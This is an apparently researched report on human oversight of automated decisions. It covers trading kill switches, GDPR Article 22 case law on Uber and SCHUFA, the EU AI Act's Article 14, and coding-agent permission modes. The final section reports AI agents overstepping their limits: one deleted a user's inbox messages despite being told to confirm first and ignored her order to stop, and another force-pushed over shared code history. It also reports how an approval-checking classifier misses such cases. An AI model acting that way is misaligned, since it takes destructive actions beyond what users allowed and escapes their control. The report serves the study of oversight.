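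The abort was useful here because the algorithm sold slowly. After 14 minutes, roughly $25 billion of orders that no control had suspended were still unsold. But the trader who made the mistake noticed it before any of the people whose job was to watch for such things. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, reports that the covering desk failed to react to 284 alerts and that the second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts.

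The trader had also approved the sale twice, which is further evidence that a confirmation message is a weak safeguard. A hard limit on the total value of a sale would have stopped the whole order, and Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million and, as in Knight's case, mainly criticised missing or badly set controls.

These cases can't show how often kill functions work, because a firm that stops a faulty algorithm within seconds is unlikely to appear in a regulator's published findings. The FCA's broader *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) doesn't show this either. It found that all ten trading firms it examined had adequate pre-trade controls, but it did not report how quickly they could use their kill functions. At some of the firms it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some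 lists of algorithms did not name the people allowed to operate them. Such a firm could repeat Goldman's mistake, since its staff may not know who is entitled to switch a control off. They may also hesitate to stop an algorithm if they aren't sure the decision is theirs.

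## The GDPR: a right to human intervention after an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives a right to the person an automated decision is about, whereas a trading firm's kill function lets the firm stop its own software. If a program refuses someone a loan or closes their account without human involvement, they can often insist that a human review the decision. The decision has usually taken effect by then, so the value of the right depends on how much of the damage the review can undo.

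### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. Automatically refusing an online credit application is one of the GDPR's own examples of such a decision.

The text gives the person a right not to be subject to such decisions, which might suggest that she has to invoke it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads it differently. Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment that lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, the article is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

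| Exception | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | An employer with tens of thousands of applicants uses software to draw up a shortlist | The company must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises the decision | A tax office uses software to detect evasion | The law itself must lay down suitable safeguards, which the CJEU takes to include at least the same three |
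| The person explicitly consents | A borrower agrees to let software decide on her application | The same as for a contract |

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. An organization may let software base such decisions on this data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### Before the decision or after it

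A human can take part before or after a loan decision is made. If a bank employee reads the software's assessment and then decides on the loan herself, she has an approval right. The decision is then not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply. If the software refuses the loan and the applicant asks for a review, an employee reconsiders the refusal and has the power to reverse it. This employee is involved only because Article 22 applies and the bank is relying on an exception.

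A company that has a person approve a decision before it takes effect does not have to offer human review afterwards. That is reasonable if the person really decides, but if she approves without looking at the case, the applicant gets neither a human decision nor a right to human review.

The law therefore needs a test for which kinds of human involvement count. Europe's data protection regulators set one out in guidelines, revised in 2018 and endorsed by their joint body, the European Data Protection Board. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on the Dutch cases about Uber and Ola drivers, the core of the test is that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and her involvement must not be merely symbolic. Under the guidelines, she should also consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's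 output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Someone who reviews the decision afterwards needs the same authority and should also consider any new information the affected person supplies.

Requiring actual influence is stricter than the test of preventive ability, which a working No button is enough to meet, and closer to the causal responsibility share. But a clerk who agrees with the software 1,000 times in a row may be rubber-stamping, or she may have carefully checked 1,000 correct recommendations. Her record of agreement can't show which, so a company that wants to rely on her involvement needs evidence of what she looked at and what would have changed her mind. Under the guidelines, companies should record how much a human takes part and at what stage.

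Authority and competence are not enough either, since the airline pilots who accepted clearances they did not understand had both.

### Uber's reviewers

Uber's ride-hailing software looks for signs of fraud by drivers. A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, asked Uber and its competitor Ola to explain the algorithms that affected their work. Those who had lost their accounts wanted to know why. The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of automated decisions, but the companies could refuse much of it if humans had made the decisions.

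In March 2021 a lower court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's argument that its Risk team had reviewed the cases, and found the human involvement sufficient. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes a separate case the next month, in which the same court treated Uber's dismissals as solely automated and ordered the company to reinstate the drivers. That ruling is weak evidence, because Uber had not defended the case.

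The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the London drivers' cases on 4 April 2023. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), it rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" and found on the facts that the reviews were "only a symbolic act". One gap in Uber's evidence was particularly damaging. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary reports that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account for good. (The same summary gives the lower court's finding of meaningful intervention as the outcome, which conflicts with Eurofound's account of the appeal.)

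Talking to the affected person can give a reviewer evidence that the software didn't have. If the software flags a driver for taking strange detours, a reviewer who looks at the same map will probably reach the same conclusion, since she has the same evidence. If she phones him, she may learn that the police had closed a bridge. Without hearing from the driver, even an honest, hard-working reviewer may be unable to correct this kind of mistake.

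According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers in the case about closed accounts, while the fourth had not shown enough to support the request. The court also held that the companies could not keep everything secret to protect their business. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

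The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million for events between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions*, from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that Uber's software, without human intervention, temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

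In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 by using software to assign rides and set the driver's pay for each one. If the courts agree, Uber couldn't comply by having employees approve each fare, because passengers won't wait for that. It would have to show that automation is necessary for its contracts with drivers, or rely on another exception, and offer a review afterwards.

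### A score that settles the matter

In Uber's case the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company, whereas in *SCHUFA* one company produced a score and another made the decision.

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. It puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

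The regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision. The CJEU took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. The decision must be solely automated. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically from personal data.
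3. It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The score was a decision in itself because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

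The bank's employee could have lent OQ the money despite the score, so she had the preventive ability that the game trees test for. The CJEU instead considered what lenders do with low scores in practice. But an average over all applicants could hide what it found. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank. It refuses 196 of the 200 with low scores, and its staff refuse 400 of the other 800 for their own reasons, such as a low income. The formula for the causal responsibility share, with $X$ as the bank's answer and $Y$ as whether the score is low, gives

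$$\frac{H(X/Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.141 + 0.8 \times 1}{0.973} \approx 85\%.$$

An applicant with a low score has a 2% chance of a loan, even though the staff seem to be firmly in charge. A measure that protects her has to focus on people in her position, as the CJEU did.

The court found it enough that a low score led to refusal in "almost all" cases, but did not say whether 70% would suffice. It also left the German court to decide whether German law provides a valid exception. The human who must be available under Article 22 may now work for the scoring company rather than the lender. A SCHUFA employee who finds a mistake can correct the score but can't grant the loan. OQ would have to go back to the bank, which might no longer offer the loan.

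### An explanation that a person can use

To contest a decision, a person needs to know the reasons for it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. This gave her no reasons to contest, since it implied that she should have been given the contract.

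The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that the person assessed was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its real assessment differed from the result it had sent her.

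The expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should at least receive the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could, however, accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

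For example, Dun & Bradstreet might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one. If she has lived there for five, she knows what to contest. But such a statement may cover only some of the factors, and she has to trust that it is true. A separate right of access lets her check the data the company holds about her.

Dun & Bradstreet objected that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied people access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

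The judgment also bears on an older academic dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. According to Metikoš, Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it gives them a right only to general information about how a system works. The CJEU has now recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

Metikoš's main objection concerns decisions in which a human takes part. The Amsterdam appeal court limited the right to solely automated decisions, whereas in 2020 the Austrian regulator had granted a request about a decision that was not solely automated. He prefers the Austrian approach, because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. This argument is good, because if an employee refuses an applicant partly because of a bad score, the applicant has as much reason to want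 an explanation as if software had refused her, and the employee may understand the score no better than she does.

### What a reversal restores

A successful review changes the decision, but it can't change what happened in the meantime. Suppose a program wrongly closes the account of a driver who takes home €100 a working day, and he asks for a review at once. A reviewer could find the mistake in two days, but she reopens the account only after 22 working days, when he has lost €2,200. The first €200 was beyond her control because the program acted before she knew about him. Like someone with an abort right who presses Stop late, she could have prevented the other €2,000 by acting sooner.

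A refused loan can be different. Suppose the applicant needs the money to buy a flat, and the seller gives her a week. If the bank admits its mistake after ten days, she has already lost the flat. The harm happened all at once, so the reviewer could not stop any of it.

| Loss | Does reversing the decision restore it? |
|---|---|
| The driver's access to the app | Yes |
| What he would have earned while the account was closed | No |
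| A rented car he had to give back because he couldn't pay for it | No |
| The applicant's chance to borrow | Yes |
| The flat she wanted to buy | No |
| Higher interest on an old debt that she meant to replace | Only from the day the new loan starts |

Money can make up for some of these losses, but the GDPR's separate right to compensation covers only damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. The driver would probably have no claim under it for the days he lost if the company used the software lawfully under one of the exceptions, made an honest mistake and corrected it as soon as he complained.

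The default also works against the person affected. The decision stands until she finds out about it, learns that software made it and asks for a review. The company must act on her request without undue delay, but it has up to a month to tell her what it has done, and two months more in complex cases. If she has to go to court, she can wait years. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won a final judgment in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in 2025.

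Requiring human approval before every decision would avoid these losses if the reviewers paid attention, but a driver who really was defrauding passengers could keep taking their money while his case waited for review. For suspected fraud, a short automatic suspension with a review within a day or two may be the best compromise. Low ratings are rarely so urgent, so a company could warn the driver a week before closing his account, which would let him object while he was still earning.

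The exceptions in Article 22 depend on contracts, laws and consent, not on whether anyone can undo the decision. A company can therefore comply with the article and still leave a person with a loss that no reviewer can repair. Whoever chose to let the software act first, usually the company's management, is responsible for that loss, not the employee who later reverses the decision.

### Changes to the rule

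The European Commission proposed an amendment to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the cases in which companies may make them. The three exceptions would stay, but the one for contracts would widen. Under the regulators' guidelines, automation is not necessary for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well. The proposal would allow a company to rely on the exception even if a human could have made the same decision. A bank with enough staff to assess every loan application could then more easily leave the decisions to software. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both adopt the proposal for it to become law.

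The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most solely automated decisions, although strict limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

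The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires companies to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The test is similar to the European one, but it matters less in Britain, because a company that fails it can usually still make the decision and offer a review afterwards. A London driver whose account a program closes by mistake will usually have to rely on that review, and on how quickly somebody carries it out.

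## The EU AI Act: override, stop button and two-person checks

The GDPR gives rights to the person a decision is about, while the EU's AI Act requires organisations to ensure that somebody can oversee AI systems it calls high-risk. These include software for hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI in products such as medical devices. The Act became law in August 2024, but its oversight rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

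The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. An employer that buys a program to screen job applications is a deployer, and the recruiter it puts in charge of the program is the overseer.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. The first three paragraphs set the general terms:

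1. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.
3. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

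The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Closest right |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | None, but the rights depend on it |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | None, but the rights depend on it |
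| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | None, but the rights depend on it |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard its output | Approval, if nothing happens without her |
| 4(d) | Override the output | Veto, if she can act before the output takes effect |
| 4(d) | Reverse the output | Correction afterwards, like a human review under the GDPR |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state | Abort |

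Three of the five clauses are about what the overseer knows. This emphasis is sound, because the airline pilots who accepted bad clearances already had a button to refuse them.

Clause 4(d) joins its options with "or", so it doesn't specify which right the overseer gets. An employer that uses a program to screen job applications could have it send rejections only after a recruiter agrees, hold each rejection for a day so that the recruiter can stop it, or send rejections immediately and let the recruiter reverse them. Each arrangement could comply. But if the recruiter is ill for a week, the program sends no rejections under the first arrangement, while under the other two it rejects everyone it ranks too low.

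*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, also reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. According to In Principle's legal analysis *Human oversight of AI systems*, the Act expressly requires a particular model of oversight only in Article 14(5), which covers biometric identification.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval right a gate and a veto a switch. They classify the oversight the Act demands as corrective, like the switch, because it is outside the process it checks. On this view, a recruiter who approves every rejection is part of the process that needs overseeing. If she is also the overseer, she has to notice her own habit of agreeing with the program. Baum and Laux consider this double role a design problem that organisations have to address.

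### What a safe state is for software

Article 14 does not define a safe state, and software that makes decisions about people has no equivalent of the industrial stop categories. If the overseer stops the screening program after 300 of 1,000 applications, the rejections it has already sent remain in force, and somebody has to assess the other 700. If a hospital stops a program that ranks patients by urgency, the most urgent patients may wait longest, so a safe halt there needs staff who can take over the ranking.

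The Act's preamble adds that, where appropriate, systems should have built-in limits that they cannot override (*Recital 73*, reproduced by DATUREX). Such limits could keep a system from disabling its own stop button.

### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification. Such a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database, according to the Act's explanation reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17*. Checking that a phone's user is its owner does not count.

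Suppose a stadium may lawfully use cameras to compare visitors' faces with a list of banned fans. When the system reports a match, the stadium may not act on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They hold the approval right jointly, so if either is away, the stadium may not remove the visitor because of the match.

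The rule resembles the two-key procedure for launching a missile, except that the two checkers don't have to act at the same moment. Under Recital 73, one of them can be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries could be enough to record the checks. Article 14 does not specify whether the second checker may see the first one's answer, although the word "separately" may imply that she should not.

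The order affects who is responsible. The table applies the definition of counterfactual responsibility to two attentive checkers.

| What happens | If neither sees the other's answer | If the second sees the first's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both confirm a false match, and guards remove an innocent visitor | Both are responsible | Both are responsible |
| The first confirms a true match, the second refuses, and a banned fan stays | Nobody is responsible | The second is responsible |
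| The first refuses a true match, and a banned fan stays | Nobody is responsible | Nobody is responsible |

Neither checker can excuse confirming a false match by pointing to the other checker or to a blurred picture. Refusing to confirm a match may leave a banned fan free to start a fight, but in most cases it is reasonable to expect checkers to refuse when they are in doubt.

Letting the second checker see the first answer makes someone responsible for more of the mistakes, but it also weakens the check. Suppose a single checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If two checkers make their mistakes independently, both confirm only 1%. If the second tends to follow the first and confirms 80% of the false matches the first confirmed, 8% get through. The log contains two confirmations in both cases. Two independent checkers also miss more true matches than one does. If each recognises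 90% of true matches, together they confirm only 81%.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or detention, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets other limits on police who identify people after the event, for example from recorded footage. To search for a particular suspect, they need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search and delete the data. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. They may not make a decision that harms someone's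 legal position based solely on the system's output. Authorisation on the second day can't protect someone whom officers questioned on the first. One officer's confirmation might also be enough to show that a decision did not rest solely on the output.

### Who has to make oversight work

Article 14 puts its duties on the provider. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Otherwise it is free to organise its own staff and resources. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

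If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This is a duty on the organisation, separate from the overseer's power to use the stop button.

This division leaves a gap, because no provision expressly requires deployers to use their systems under human oversight. *In Principle* describes how a deployer might exploit this gap by reading Article 26(2) to mean only that a deployer that chooses to have oversight must pick qualified people. The two-person rule could then be the only case where the Act makes human checks compulsory.

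In Principle rejects that reading. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, and deployers must follow the instructions. Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they carry out oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. In Principle's interpretation is better, because otherwise providers would have to build controls that nobody had to use. It is weakest where the provider's instructions leave out oversight, and the Act would be clearer if it stated the duty directly.

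Even a careful provider can't control the deployer's workplace. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the deployer decides who reviews the output, how long they have, how to measure their productivity and what happens when they disagree with the system. A deployer that requires a written explanation to override the system, but only one click to agree with it, makes agreeing easier.

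### An overseer with a button but no time

Suppose the screening program handles 400 applications a day, and the employer names one recruiter as its overseer. She can override any result and has a stop button. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds per application. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48, and the other 352 go through unexamined.

If the program wrongly rejects one of those 352 applicants, it would be unfair to blame her. She could have reversed the rejection, but she had no way of knowing which application to open. Stopping the program would have prevented it but also halted the company's recruitment, and an employer that allows 72 seconds per application would probably object to that. She could reasonably have told the employer that she was checking only 12% of the results. If she did and nothing changed, the employer is responsible for what followed.

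Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports similar concerns from Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law who has written a commentary on Article 14. She says civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI that they lack the time or understanding to influence, which she calls setting the human up for failure.

The Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the employee who oversees the system. An employer who gives her a stop button but not enough time to decide whether to use it has probably failed to give her the "necessary support" that the Act requires. The Act does not explicitly mention time, and an employer might try to exploit that. But DLA Piper, drawing on a checklist that the European Data Protection Supervisor wrote for EU institutions, says a reviewer needs time and information as well as authority, competence and independence.

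If the screen showed the recruiter a rank and no reasons, the provider may have failed in its duty to let her interpret the output. If it showed the reasons but nobody had taught her to read them, her employer is at fault. The recruiter is most responsible if she had the time, information and training and still approved everything without looking, although that would be a matter for her employer rather than the AI Act.

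An employer that names an overseer keeps its own duties. Some organisations seem to think that naming one is enough. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked for evidence of human oversight often produce an organisational chart.

A later inquiry would have to establish what the person overseeing the system saw and whether she could still have intervened. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, observes that many organisations can show that someone overrode a system, but far fewer can reconstruct what that person saw. Royce Priem replies that logs compiled afterwards can't supply this, so the system has to record it when the decision is made. The Act's logging duty helps only if the logs include what the person saw, and keeping them for six months may not be long enough if a rejected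 applicant goes to court.

### Can Article 14 work?

The main doubt is whether people can catch a machine's mistakes even under good conditions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper treats this as a failure that clause 4(b) anticipates but can't prevent. Because the figure is a share of the errors, it does not show on its own whether the clinicians made more or fewer mistakes than they would have without the AI. The experiment is good evidence that professionals defer to machines, but weaker evidence that human oversight is pointless.

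A broader objection is that people can't properly oversee a machine that is better than they are at the task. In Principle replies that only humans understand the wider context in which a system operates, and that overseers may use other software to help them as long as they understand what is going on. It accepts that this may slow or even halt some systems. The reply is convincing when the overseer has to judge whether a decision is fair to someone in unusual circumstances, but less so when she has to notice that a program that reads scans better than she does has misread one.

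Fink's position lies between the two. She argues that humans are not good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithms, but can give the people affected a hearing. She thinks oversight works best when an organisation decides beforehand what the oversight is for and gives people tasks they can do well. That fits the Uber case, where a reviewer who phoned the driver could have learned something that wasn't available to the software. Fink also warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to weaken other safeguards. Article 14 supports this warning, since it is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. Her commentary organises the article around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The deployer largely controls the working environment.

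TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists common assumptions about oversight that it describes as mistaken. They include the beliefs that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the system, and that explaining a system's output improves oversight.

Baum and Laux offer a partial defence, arguing that a careful overseer who never intervenes can still be useful because she would have stopped a bad output if one had appeared. They also describe control that does not depend on fast reactions. Nobody can veto a car's emergency braking in time, but a person can set its sensitivity in advance and adjust it after seeing how the car behaves. This may be the only practical control over very fast systems. However, it could not protect a particular applicant from a wrongful rejection, and clause 4(d) requires the overseer to be able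 to act "in any particular situation".

Testing could settle some of this dispute. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects methods to range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes detailed checklist questions for hiring software, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the screen shows several alternatives instead of a single prediction.

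A checklist can show that the recruiter has a stop button, but not that she notices mistakes. An employer could test whether she does by mixing 50 applications that the program had wrongly rejected into her normal work and counting how many she caught. If she caught only five, the employer would know that her oversight was failing.

### A draft standard and a later start

A harmonised standard sets out technical ways to meet a law's requirements, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, lists it as prEN 18229-3, published on 7 August 2026 and open for public comment until 7 October.

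The committee has moved human oversight between parts of the standard. *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute ISS, describes a first part that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. In March 2026 oversight shared the third part with transparency, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the third part now covers only oversight. DIN describes the draft as terms, requirements and guidance for any sector, primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It is therefore unlikely to specify how many minutes a recruiter needs for each application.

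The delay to the standards is one reason why the EU postponed the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, also blames the late arrival of guidance and national authorities. It changes the dates for high-risk systems, including the duties in Articles 14 and 26:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
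| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully put a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without complying, unless the provider significantly changes the design. An employer could buy a screening program in 2029 that was never designed to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for any one product, but it gives providers a reason to avoid large redesigns, including ones that would improve oversight.

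The amendments leave the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but alter some related rules. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence and training. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime, so the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The supervisor of a driverless forklift, for example, will get her powers from that regulation. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26.

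*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the end of 2027, only contracts can settle whether the human fallback works in practice. A company that buys a screening program today could require the provider to supply a working override, a display of the reasons for each rejection and a record of what the overseer saw. The company would still have to give the overseer time to use them.

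## AI coding agents: from approving each action to interrupting

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model does programming tasks by reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results, often on the programmer's own computer and with her access rights. The programmer can often choose whether to approve each step or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

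Many programmers start by approving each action a coding agent takes and move towards letting it work and interrupting when needed. Claude Code is a useful example because its maker, Anthropic, has published figures on how people supervise it. However, Anthropic sells the product, and outsiders can't check most of these figures.

### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to remove code that a project no longer needs. The agent searches the files, edits a dozen of them, runs some tests and deletes what is left over. In manual mode, it searches and reads files without asking her. Before it edits a file or runs most commands, it shows her a permission prompt and waits, so she has an approval right over those actions.

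She can also click "don't ask again", which approves a whole class of commands from then on. Users can write such rules in a settings file too, and list other actions the agent must always ask about or never take.

Users can easily misjudge how much a standing permission covers. A rule that allows a code formatter permits little else, but a rule that allows any Python command permits anything a Python program can do, including deleting all the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose task was to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a script of several commands and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which can change the contents of any file the user can edit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) adds that such approvals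 only widen what an agent may do, because the products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

Finally, she can bypass the prompts altogether. That leaves her with an abort right, since she can still interrupt the agent while it works.

| Arrangement in Claude Code | Who decides on a risky command | If the user does nothing | User's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | The user | The command waits | Approval |
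| Standing permission | The user, in advance | The command runs | Abort |
| Auto mode | A second AI model | The command runs unless the model blocks it | Abort, plus approval after repeated blocks |
| Bypassed prompts | Nobody | The command runs | Abort |

Operators have the right to approve or abort an agent's actions only if the program around the model enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. She had neither an approval right nor an abort right, because her instructions were only text for the model to interpret.

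Other coding agents have different defaults. Zhong and colleagues compared six of them, with Claude Code in manual mode. Claude Code asked before changing files in the project folder, whereas Codex and Cursor changed them without asking. Outside that folder, Codex asked before reading files and blocked writing to them, while Cursor allowed both. Codex and Cursor also ran commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files a command can reach, and could offer to run a failed command again outside it. In Claude Code, the sandbox was optional.

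Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a scale based on the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, she shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, she gives feedback while the agent plans and does the work.
4. As an approver, she mainly answers the agent's requests for permission.
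5. As an observer, she watches and has only an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues use "operator" more narrowly than the rest of this report, where it covers anyone who can approve, veto or abort. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability, and the choice of modes in Claude Code supports this. But their scale ranks levels more by who leads the work than by who can stop it. Even at the first level, an agent that suggests an action must wait for the user's approval, so users can have approval rights near either end of the scale.

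### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command.
2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
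3. A separate AI model, the classifier, checks everything else, including most commands. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass re-examines whatever the first one flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

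In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to shared code. The agent then tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, and the classifier treated the clean-up request as permission.

Wang and colleagues give reasons to expect this kind of mistake. They studied 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users for approval while the agent worked, and none relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. They argued against relying on a model alone because a user's request is often too vague to show what she would accept, and no model can supply information she never gave. An attacker who can mislead the agent might also mislead the model that checks it.

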